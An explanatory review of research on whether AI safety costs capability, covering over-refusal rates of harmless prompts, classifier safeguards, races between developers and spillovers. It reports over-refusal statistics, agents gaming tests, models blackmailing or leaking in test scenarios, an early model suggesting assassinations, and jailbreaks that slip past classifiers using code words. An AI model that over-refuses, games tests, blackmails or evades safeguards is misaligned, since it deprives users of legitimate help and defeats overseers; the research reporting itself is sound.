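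Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training damaged reasoning because the safe responses were written by people or other models, which pulled the model toward a way of reasoning unlike its own. To test this, they asked the model to put each response into its own words and then trained it on the reworded version. The average reasoning score of a smaller model, s1.1-7B, fell from 57.8 to 18.5 percent with the original short refusals, but only to 48.7 percent with the reworded ones. The model lost more reasoning ability when the training text differed more from its own.

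The rewording reduced the share of safe responses to one set of jailbreaks from 98.8 to 91.2 percent. But with a second data set, it doubled the reasoning score from 21.1 to 42.3 percent and left average safety on the refusal and jailbreak tests unchanged. With a third, it recovered only 3.4 points. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. This suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed to recognise harmful requests, and that 1,000 foreign examples may have been far more than it needed.

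Another way to limit the damage is to change less of the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, started from evidence that a few directions in a model's internal activity largely control whether it refuses. Ordinary training nevertheless changes the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) in dozens of directions at once. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, prevents this by freezing each original weight matrix *W* and adding a small correction:

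*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *α* sets the size of the correction, and *r* is its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. When *r* is 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row, so training adjusts only 10,000 numbers.

A rank-1 correction made three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, about as safe as full training on the short refusals did, and kept their reasoning close to its original level. Scores fell slightly in a few cases, such as coding for the largest model, and rose in others. But the method did not work well on an instruction-following model with no special training in reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which a complex skill, spread over many directions, survives a small unnecessary change better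 than a simple skill does. They did not test jailbreaks, which they regard as a problem for other defences.

A third approach trains for safety and reasoning at the same time and removes conflicts between the two. At each step of training there is a direction in which to change the weights for safety, *g*ₛ, and another for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. When these point partly against each other, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, replace the safety direction with

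*g̃*ₛ = *g*ₛ − (⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

where ⟨*g*ₛ, *g*ᵣ⟩ is negative if the directions conflict. For example, let the reasoning direction be (1, 0) and the safety direction (−0.6, 0.8). The formula changes the safety direction to (0, 0.8), which keeps the part that does not affect reasoning and drops the part that would undo it. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, so some damage can still build up over a long training run.

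Sun and colleagues' method raised the average score of a model with 7 billion weights on safety tests from 44.0 to 92.8 percent, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 percent. Some losses on individual tests were larger, and its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights gained slightly on the general tests, while DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge. The formula made only a small difference on one mathematics test, where the model scored 93.1 percent with it and 90.6 percent when Sun and colleagues left it out and kept the rest of their method.

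*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause. Later experiments do not support the claim that this loss is inevitable. Most of the loss that Huang and colleagues measured came from their training method, and better methods reduced it to a few points or less on most tests. The evidence is limited, however, because most of the models are small and the experiments mainly treat safety as a willingness to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses every such request could still act against its developer's intentions when it works as an agent, and these experiments do not measure how much performance would be lost by preventing that.

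### Harmless requests that the model refuses

A model can keep all its ability and still become less useful if it refuses requests it could safely fulfil. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured lost ability and unnecessary refusals separately in the Qwen3 family of open models. They compared training on short refusals with their own method, in which the model writes its training data. They tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, record the reasoning it produces, and discard any response that a separate safety model judges unsafe. They then train the model on the remaining responses and its ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

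| Qwen3 model and training | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights, original | 45.0% | 66.5% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 billion, short refusals | 40.6% | 11.8% | 83.6% |
| 0.6 billion, ThinkSafe | 44.0% | 33.9% | 6.4% |
| 1.7 billion weights, original | 64.9% | 36.1% | 1.2% |
| 1.7 billion, short refusals | 64.0% | 5.8% | 61.6% |
| 1.7 billion, ThinkSafe | 64.4% | 9.6% | 2.0% |

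(The harmful answers are those on StrongREJECT, one of three tests of harmfulness in the study.)

The 4-billion-weight model's reasoning score hardly changed after training on short refusals, falling from 74.5 to 74.3 percent, but the share of harmless prompts it refused rose from 0.8 to 32 percent. Testing only its reasoning would have missed this increase. The damage to reasoning was much smaller than in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, although the training data were of the same kind. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used low-rank updates throughout.

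Their own method shows that a model can become safer without refusing half of all harmless prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave about a quarter as many harmful answers as before and refused hardly any more harmless prompts. The smallest model did less well and still answered a third of the harmful questions, so a developer that wanted the lowest possible rate of harmful answers would have had to accept many more refusals of harmless prompts.

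In experiments by Sun and colleagues, safety training again hurt performance mainly by making the model refuse harmless prompts. Their 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7 percent of these prompts on average across three tests, and safety training raised this to 47.7 percent. When they added harmless prompts to the training and rewarded the model for answering them, the rate fell to 22.3 percent, but the average score on two safety tests also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1 percent. They report a loss of only 0.7 points in general ability, but this figure seems to come from the model trained without the added harmless prompts, because the safety scores reported with it match that model's. If so, the same model also refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in these tests.

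These percentages are much higher than the rates ordinary users would see, because the tests consist of harmless prompts that look harmful. If one request in a thousand were of that kind, a model that wrongly refuses 22 percent of them would wrongly refuse about one request in 4,500 overall. These refusals would mostly affect a few groups, such as security researchers, toxicologists and crime novelists, whose ordinary work resembles what the model is trained to refuse.

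How much usefulness a developer gives up also depends on what it counts as harmful. Huang and colleagues include a request for a Spanish swear word among their examples of harmful requests. Learning to refuse it raises a model's score on the safety test but doesn't make the model less likely to cause serious harm. Developers could reduce the loss of usefulness with little effort by removing such requests from the training.

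### Safeguards outside the model

A developer can also leave the model as it is and screen its prompts and answers. The model keeps its full ability, but screening takes extra computing and wrongly blocks some legitimate requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Anthropic to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate thousands of examples of each, and trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway, so users do not have to wait for a check of the complete answer.

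Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two versions of a system for blocking jailbreaks. The early version was very hard to defeat but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical. The improved version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. Refusals of users' ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. In an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, one of the 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

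In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to close the remaining gaps and reduce the computing required. Some attackers had defeated the first system by making the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals, so that its answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. A new classifier that reads the question and answer together let through less than half as many serious attacks per attempt, but it needed about 50 percent more computing than the original pair of classifiers.

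They then added a smaller classifier, at about a third of the cost, to screen all traffic first. It passes only about 10 percent of exchanges to the larger one. The combined cost is therefore about

1/3 + 1/10 ≈ 0.43

of what it would cost to run the larger classifier on everything. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost. It also catches some attacks that the larger classifier misses, so the final system uses both to judge suspicious exchanges.

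| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in compute relative to their own more compute-intensive classifier, not the 2025 system. This is consistent with the other figures, since that classifier's overhead is about 36 percent, 1.5 times the 2025 system's 23.7 percent, and a fortieth of 36 percent is 0.9 percent. For a company that uses a quarter of its compute to serve customers, the 2025 system would have taken about 6 percent of all its compute, and the new one would take about a quarter of 1 percent. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as an 87 percent drop from the original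 system, although the two rates come from different models and different users.

This is the clearest measured case of a developer moving its frontier outward, since the second system is safer, cheaper to run and less annoying to users than the first. But all the measurements come from the company that built it, and they cover one narrow kind of misuse. Few customers need detailed instructions for making nerve agents, whereas in computer security legitimate and criminal work often look the same, so a classifier this strict would probably refuse many more honest requests. The protection is also incomplete. Expert testers found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, which had two classifiers and no probe, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

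The safeguards also reduce performance for attackers who disguise their requests to get past the classifiers. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent of questions correctly when asked normally. When researchers disguised the questions and answers with two known jailbreaks, it answered 32 percent correctly with one and 49 percent with the other. A better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

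### Making the safe design perform better

Shah and colleagues advise developers to look for design choices that make a system easier to keep safe, and then to improve the safe design until it sacrifices as little performance as possible. They call this expanding the frontier. Most safety research already takes the opposite route, starting from the best-performing design and making it safer, which also moves the frontier.

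Their main example is a developer that requires its agents to explain their reasoning in ordinary language. This would help people and automatic monitors notice when an agent plans to cheat or cause harm, but it might slow the agent down. They advise the developer to measure the slowdown and the safety gain on realistic tasks, then try to make the readable design faster.

Developers trained models to write out their reasoning because it improved the answers, and the written reasoning turned out to be useful for oversight too. In experiments that Shah and colleagues describe, a monitor that read an agent's reasoning was much better at detecting when the agent gamed its tests than a monitor that saw only its actions. Written reasoning does not always accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, but a monitor can still learn a lot from it.

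Other safe designs seem to reduce performance too much to be worth using. One proposal is an agent that chooses at random among its better plans rather than simply taking the best one, on the theory that the highest-scoring plan is the most likely to exploit a mistake in its instructions. This makes the agent worse at everything, including tasks where its instructions contain no mistake, and Shah and colleagues do not expect the added safety to justify the loss. They are more hopeful about training an agent only on the short-term results of its actions, with an overseer who approves or rejects its longer plans. The agent then has less reason to set up an elaborate trick that would be rewarded only many steps later, and the overseer's approval restores some of the planning ability that short-term training removes.

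The advantage of readable reasoning may not last. A model might reason better in its own internal numbers than in words, and developers would then have to give up some performance to keep the reasoning readable. Shah and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how large that loss would be.

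## When work on one advances the other

Work on safety can advance capability, and vice versa. These spillovers are clear exceptions to the single-budget claim, which assumes that spending on one adds nothing to the other. The most important example so far is training on human feedback. Safety researchers developed it to make AI systems do what people want, and it turned language models into popular products.

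### Training on human feedback

After its initial training, a language model can only continue a text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or may add three more questions, since both are common on the internet. To change this, a developer asks people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. It uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

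P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Unless the developer tells them otherwise, people who compare a model's answers tend to prefer ones that are clear and correct, and ones that do not explain how to poison somebody. Both preferences go into the same score, so training can make the model both more useful and safer.

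The gain in usefulness was very large. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo also reports researcher Beth Barnes's caveat that the small model had probably learned these particular raters' tastes. Even so, few other methods could have made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

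The training that Anthropic reported on in 2022 made large models more capable, but models with fewer than about 10 billion weights lost some capability. Anthropic concluded that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", which large models can learn alongside coding or summarising.

However, a developer can separate training for helpfulness from training for harmlessness. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 on feedback to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, quote a tester who used the model between these two stages. It tried to satisfy every request, and when he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. At that stage, feedback had made the model more useful and more dangerous. Most of the commercial gain probably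 came from the helpfulness training, while the refusals that made the model safer came later and had drawbacks of their own. Work that safety researchers began did advance capability, but a company could use it to make a model more helpful without also making it safer.

### How large a spillover must be

Any spillover at all disproves the premise that safety spending adds nothing to capability. It takes a much larger one to remove the trade-off. Suppose a developer has 100 units to divide, spends *s* of them on safety research, and gets as much capability from each of those units as from σ (sigma) units of capability research. Its effective capability research is then

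(100 − *s*) + σ*s* = 100 − (1 − σ)*s*

Under the single-budget claim, σ is zero. The table uses *s* = 10 and Gan's assumption that the pace of progress rises with the square root of resources.

| σ | Effective capability research | Pace, compared with no safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 97% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 110 | 105% |

When σ is between zero and one, safety research helps capability but still slows it, because the same money would have done more in capability research. A developer gains capability by moving money to safety only when σ is above one.

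Feedback training probably had a σ far above one in 2022. A project with such a high σ doesn't need a safety budget, because any developer that wants capability will pay for it. Guest and colleagues similarly advise governments and foundations to fund the alignment work that reduces risk most relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful. Once a safety method pays for itself, companies treat it as ordinary product development. The work that still depends on a safety budget, such as checking whether a model would sabotage its successor, mostly has a low σ. Developers can therefore face a real trade-off in next year's budget even if many past safety projects also produced profitable capability gains.

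### Spillovers from capability to safety

Capability work can also help safety. Anthropic's result on model size is one example, since researchers with only small models would have concluded that feedback training always reduces capability. Better reasoning can also help. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in 2024, scored about four times as high as its predecessor on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks. A model that reasons before it answers may recognise that a request for a story about a chemist is an attempt to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

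But reasoning does not by itself make a model safer. The training that taught s1.1-32B to reason also made it give harmful answers more than three times as often. The difference between this model and o1 is probably what their developers taught them to reason about. OpenAI trained o1 to think about its safety rules, while the makers of s1.1-32B gave it problems to solve.

Capability work has also produced models whose reasoning people can read, but this safety benefit may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that reasoning is becoming harder to monitor as frontier models improve.

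The most ambitious plan for AI safety depends on spillovers of this kind. The researcher who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for checking AI work that people cannot easily check) described the plan in a reply to Ngo. Each generation of AI must not take over or sabotage safety work, and must be capable enough to help make the next generation safe. If this works, every gain in capability also makes AI better at safety research.

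Ngo objects that nobody can reliably tell how close a model is to taking over, so a company could believe the plan was succeeding until it failed. He also points out that training a model to do alignment research is very similar to training it to do capability research. An agent that can design an experiment on deception can probably design one on faster training. Training for either kind of research would then make the agent better at the other, and the net effect on safety would depend on which kind the company assigns to its agents.

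### The negative alignment tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) draws on the history of feedback training to argue that researchers should look for safety methods that also improve capability. An alignment tax is negative if a system performs better because it is aligned. The argument starts from the assumption that commercial pressure will produce ever more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. Developers under that pressure may refuse a safety method that makes their models worse, but they will adopt one that makes their models better, even if they care nothing about safety. In the best imaginable case, a method would eliminate the risk of extinction and improve capability so much that nobody could compete without it.

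Feedback training supports this argument's claim about adoption, because all the leading companies took it up. The essay's other proposals are more speculative. It suggests that building systems to take account of other agents' interests, roughly as empathy leads people to do, would make them both safer and better at working with people. It also accepts that some trade-offs would remain. A better method can allow more of both safety and capability, but a developer who has reached its limits still has to choose between more of one and more of the other.

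One reader of the essay pointed out that "alignment tax" can mean either the average effect of alignment work on usefulness, which may well be a gain, or the extra difficulty of building the nearest safe form of very powerful AI compared with the nearest dangerous form. For example, feedback training might double the usefulness of today's models, while stopping a much stronger model from deceiving its overseers might take five years of work and add nothing to sales. The tax would then be negative in the first sense and very large in the second, and developers would have every reason to do only the profitable alignment work.

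The essay cites a survey as evidence that alignment researchers do not see their work as opposed to capability. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, ran the survey in the spring of 2024. About 125 respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

| Statement | Somewhat or strongly disagreed |
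|---|---|
| "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done" | about 70% |
| "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals" | about 65% |

The respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer, and expected them to be much more hostile to capability work than they were.

AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, so the sample is not random. Respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as well as from small non-profits. Most were under 30, and 18 percent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. One reader of AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which also covers a second survey, suspected in a comment that the long questionnaire had attracted junior people with time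 to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the alignment sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year.

The wording of AE Studio's survey is a bigger problem than its sample. One statement refers to "some probability" of helping capability, which could mean one chance in a thousand, and almost all research carries that much risk. The other calls the two goals mutually exclusive, which would mean that nobody can pursue both. A researcher who thought that safety work slowed capability by 20 percent could disagree with both statements, and so could one who thought it sped capability up. Two respondents told AE Studio that the questions were unclear.

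Berg and colleagues' own explanation gives little support to the negative alignment tax. They thought the respondents believed capability was advancing so fast that alignment research was unlikely to speed it up much. More than 60 percent of respondents also supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, so most were not indifferent to faster progress. The survey is good evidence that few of them want to ban research with side effects on capability, but it cannot establish whether those side effects are large or good.

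### How alignment researchers advanced capability

Ngo tells the same history as a warning. He joined DeepMind's safety team in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and he includes himself among the people he criticises. He claims that alignment researchers did so much to advance capability at the three leading companies that the distinction between the two kinds of research lost most of its meaning.

OpenAI researchers had ambitious theories about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Geoffrey Irving, for example, proposed that two AI systems should debate in front of a human judge. But their engineering work was on human feedback, and Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capability would have done almost the same. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed for larger language models partly because he wanted models good enough to discuss human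 values. John Schulman presented WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project because looking up facts might make a model more honest. ChatGPT grew out of that project, and a researcher from the time described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into the field.

Irving then moved to DeepMind, where few people had taken language models seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a language model trained on human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had doubted that this training would work, but later said it was necessary for building "a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper described a general assistant as a laboratory for alignment. No such assistant existed, so the company had to build one before it could align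 it.

Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of feedback training, has defended the work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also argues that holding such methods back creates an overhang of easy improvements that developers would later make all at once. On this view, slower progress now would mean more sudden progress later, when models would be more dangerous.

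Ngo finds both arguments weak. He reads OpenAI's comparison as evidence that human feedback did much more than training on examples could, and notes that an early Microsoft chatbot that lacked feedback training behaved erratically. Against the overhang argument, he observes that safety researchers used it to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would stay scarce. The last of these was hardware, but AI investment then made up 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight work agrees that the overhang arguments look bad in retrospect.

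Ngo's history is strong evidence that safety research can advance capability a great deal, but it does not show how much sooner the advances came than they would have otherwise. The safety researchers may have brought the technology forward by only six months, if another team would have trained a popular chatbot by then, or by three years or more, if nobody else would have tried sooner. Ngo declines to estimate this, and says he is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who produce the opposite of what they intended, and do not face up to it, should not have great power.

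The Anthropic researcher accepts much of the history but disputes the conclusion. The researcher argues that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so fixing them will almost inevitably increase sales, and that the present should be compared with a world in which nobody had done this work. AI systems in that world might do much more harm because they showed less restraint, might not reason in words that people could read, and might be useless for any task that a computer cannot score. Ngo replies that most of what has gone well was luck. The history alone cannot settle the disagreement, because the same researchers worked on the same models and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

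The exchange also revealed a drawback of spillovers that is easier to verify. The Anthropic researcher now publishes less, partly because some of the work makes models more commercially valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. A company can share a safety method with every developer immediately if it has no commercial value, but may keep it secret if it also improves the product. The company's own models then get better while other companies' models stay less safe.

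### When a spillover adds to the danger

In Carlsmith's terms, a developer is safe if the most powerful system it has built lies within the range it can handle safely. If a project extends that range by four points and raises the developer's capability by one, the margin of safety grows by three. But a project that extends the range by two and raises capability by five shrinks the margin by three, even though it improves safety knowledge. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. Alignment work can cause it by producing insights that improve capability, making existing AI systems more useful to researchers, or attracting investors.

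A partial improvement in safety can also do harm by making a dangerous system worth releasing. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. In an example with invented numbers, a company would earn 10 from a release, and the public, including the company, would gain 50. In a catastrophe, the company would lose 100 and the public would lose 10,000.

| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | Does it release? | Public's expected result |
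|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | No | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | Yes | 50 − 500 = −450 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | Yes | 50 − 10 = +40 |

The company is willing to release a system at any risk below 10 percent, but a release benefits the public only when the risk is below 0.5 percent. Safety work that cuts the risk from 20 to 5 percent therefore leaves the public much worse off, even though the system is four times safer, because the company becomes willing to release it. More safety work would solve the problem if it brought the risk below 0.5 percent. Otherwise the remedy has to come from outside the company, and Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block releases when the risk is between 0.5 and 10 percent.

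Safety work can also create false confidence. Feedback trains a model to avoid behaviour that its raters recognise as bad, so faults they cannot recognise may survive in a model that seems polite and careful. If managers or regulators take that impression as evidence of safety, they may drop precautions. And making a system reliably do what its developer wants makes it more dangerous if the developer wants to do harm.

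Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be very beneficial if its funders guard against these problems. None of the problems depends on safety and capability competing for money. The relative progress problem is worst when they do not compete, because a developer then has no financial reason to hold back.

### What comparisons between models can show

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many finished models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model as usual and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

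The July 2026 audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports more mixed results for AI agents. It began with up to 22 models from nine organisations, released in 2024 and 2025, and later grew to 41 models from 12 organisations. The auditors measured capability with a general knowledge test and a test of graduate-level science knowledge. They calculated rank correlations, which are +1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

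| What the test measures | Correlation with capability, first group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models did better at ordinary tasks, but they were not consistently safer or less safe. In the first group of models, the more capable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak. Adding newer models weakened that link enough that it may be due to chance, although the new estimate is uncertain enough that the original figure could still be right.

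The correlation also depended on how a benchmark was scored. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. When the auditors gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, scores correlated with general knowledge at +0.71. When they counted only how often a model correctly labelled safe records, the correlation fell to +0.16. On the benchmark's official score, a program that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models, so a rising score on such a test could mean either better judgement or just a greater tendency to label records unsafe.

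Correlations across only a few models can easily mislead. Across seven models, the auditors found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety, clearing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, which looked like a strong trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

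Models of similar capability sometimes differed greatly in safety. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano each answered about 50 percent of the science questions correctly. In runs with valid output, the Meta model resisted 31 percent of attacks that hid instructions in the data it was reading, and the OpenAI model resisted 94 percent. In the blackmail scenarios, Mistral-Large chose to blackmail or leak 85 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, a more capable model. After the auditors adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail test and more than half in the jailbreak test. Some developers therefore seem to make much safer models than others at the same capability, although the auditors could not tell whether this came from better methods, more spending or different priorities.

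Such comparisons cannot reveal a trade-off inside a company. Suppose three companies have different amounts of money and talent, and each must divide its total between capability and safety, so that every point added to one is taken from the other. Each company builds two models, one weighted more towards safety and the other more towards capability.

| Company | Total points | Safety-focused model | Capability-focused model |
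|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | capability 60, safety 40 | capability 70, safety 30 |
| Medium | 140 | capability 80, safety 60 | capability 90, safety 50 |
| Large | 180 | capability 100, safety 80 | capability 110, safety 70 |

Within each company, gaining ten points of capability means losing exactly ten points of safety. Yet capability and safety have a correlation of +0.83 across the six models, because the large company has more of both. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that safety and capability support each other, but a manager at any of the three companies would know that raising one lowers the other.

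Comparing models from one company is an imperfect way to measure the trade-off between safety and capability, because the company's total resources also change. If those resources grow from 100 to 140 units in a year, its next model can score higher on both while the trade-off stays as strict as before. To measure the trade-off, a developer would have to train the same model twice with the same total resources and change only the share that goes to safety.

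## How rivalry between developers affects safety

The single-budget claim matters in practice because rivals may overtake a developer that gives up capability for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. It warns that developers who ignore safety may build AGI first, because building it that way is faster and easier. Economists have built several models of such a race. The models differ on how much danger rivalry adds, mostly because of a few assumptions.

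### Why cheaper safety can leave the risk unchanged

Robert Trager and colleagues built a model of competing AI developers in 2022, and the group Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app. The group introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns the method. The puzzle is why the systems that companies deploy a few years later are still as risky as before.

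The mechanism in the model is risk compensation, where people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets still protect people on balance, even if some drivers and cyclists become less careful. An AI company has an extra reason to take more risk, because doing so can put it ahead of its rivals.

In an example with invented numbers, developers A and B compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses a speed, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined speed. The winner's system may cause a catastrophe, which makes the prize worthless. The chance of catastrophe is proportional to the winner's speed and is one third at a speed of 100. Both developers settle at 100, because neither would gain by going faster or slower while the other stayed there.

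A breakthrough then halves the risk at every speed. If A raises its speed to 150 while B stays at 100, A's chance of winning rises to 60 percent and its risk is 25 percent. A's expected prize is 0.60 × 0.75 × 100 = 45, compared with 42 if it had stayed at 100. B's expected prize drops to 33, and B can raise it to 38 by matching A's speed.

| Situation | Speed of each developer | Chance of catastrophe | Expected prize for each |
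|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 100 | 33% | 33 |
| After it, at the old speed | 100 | 17% | 42 |
| After it, at a higher speed | 150 | 25% | 38 |
| After it, at twice the old speed | 200 | 33% | 33 |

If neither developer can go faster than 150, both stop there, having given up half of the safety gain for speed. If they can go faster, each keeps trying to outpace the other until both reach 200. The risk is then back to one third, and neither expects to earn more than before the breakthrough.

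Modeling Cooperation calls the limit on speed the performance boundary. Going beyond it is prohibitively expensive, so once developers reach it, any further improvement in safety reduces the risk. If the boundary is 150, a breakthrough that would cut the risk by a third leaves it at 33 percent, because both developers speed up to 150. Only a larger improvement would reduce the risk. Two developers who cared nothing about catastrophe would have been at 150 from the start, with a risk of 50 percent, and the original breakthrough would have halved it. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are already as reckless as they can be.

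The complete loss of the gain in the example depends on assuming that the breakthrough cuts risk by the same proportion at every speed and that speed carries no penalty until the boundary. In Gan's scenario of three racing companies, most of the gain remains. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tests, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. A safety division can make important discoveries and still reduce the danger less than it hoped if other people decide how fast the company goes.

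### More firms and more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study how the number of firms affects the chance of an existential catastrophe, which they call "doom". Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI.

They find that splitting the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. To see one reason why, suppose again that a firm's chance of winning is its share of total speed. With one equal rival, a firm that speeds up by 10 percent raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. With nine equal rivals, the same increase in speed raises its chance from 10 to 10.9 percent, a relative gain of 9 percent. Moving a unit of resources from safety to speed therefore raises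 a firm's chance of winning by a larger proportion when it has more rivals.

Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources to divide between safety and speed. Two firms with 50 units each might put 20 each into speed, or 40 in total. Ten firms with ten units each might put six each into speed, or 60 in total. The industry has the same resources in both cases, but with ten firms, 20 fewer units go to safety.

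The model also has a critical market size. Below it, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain. Above it, the firm can expect to lose, but firms race anyway. To see how that can be rational, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe, that a catastrophe costs every firm 300, and that its chance is 30 percent whoever wins:

winner: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20

loser: −0.3 × 300 = −90

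Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, each firm would rather win than lose. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related prediction that the United States and China will undervalue waiting because each fears coming second.

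This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology, build it as fast as they can and ask governments to regulate it. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure on each to sacrifice safety. Even without such a rule, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may be better off.

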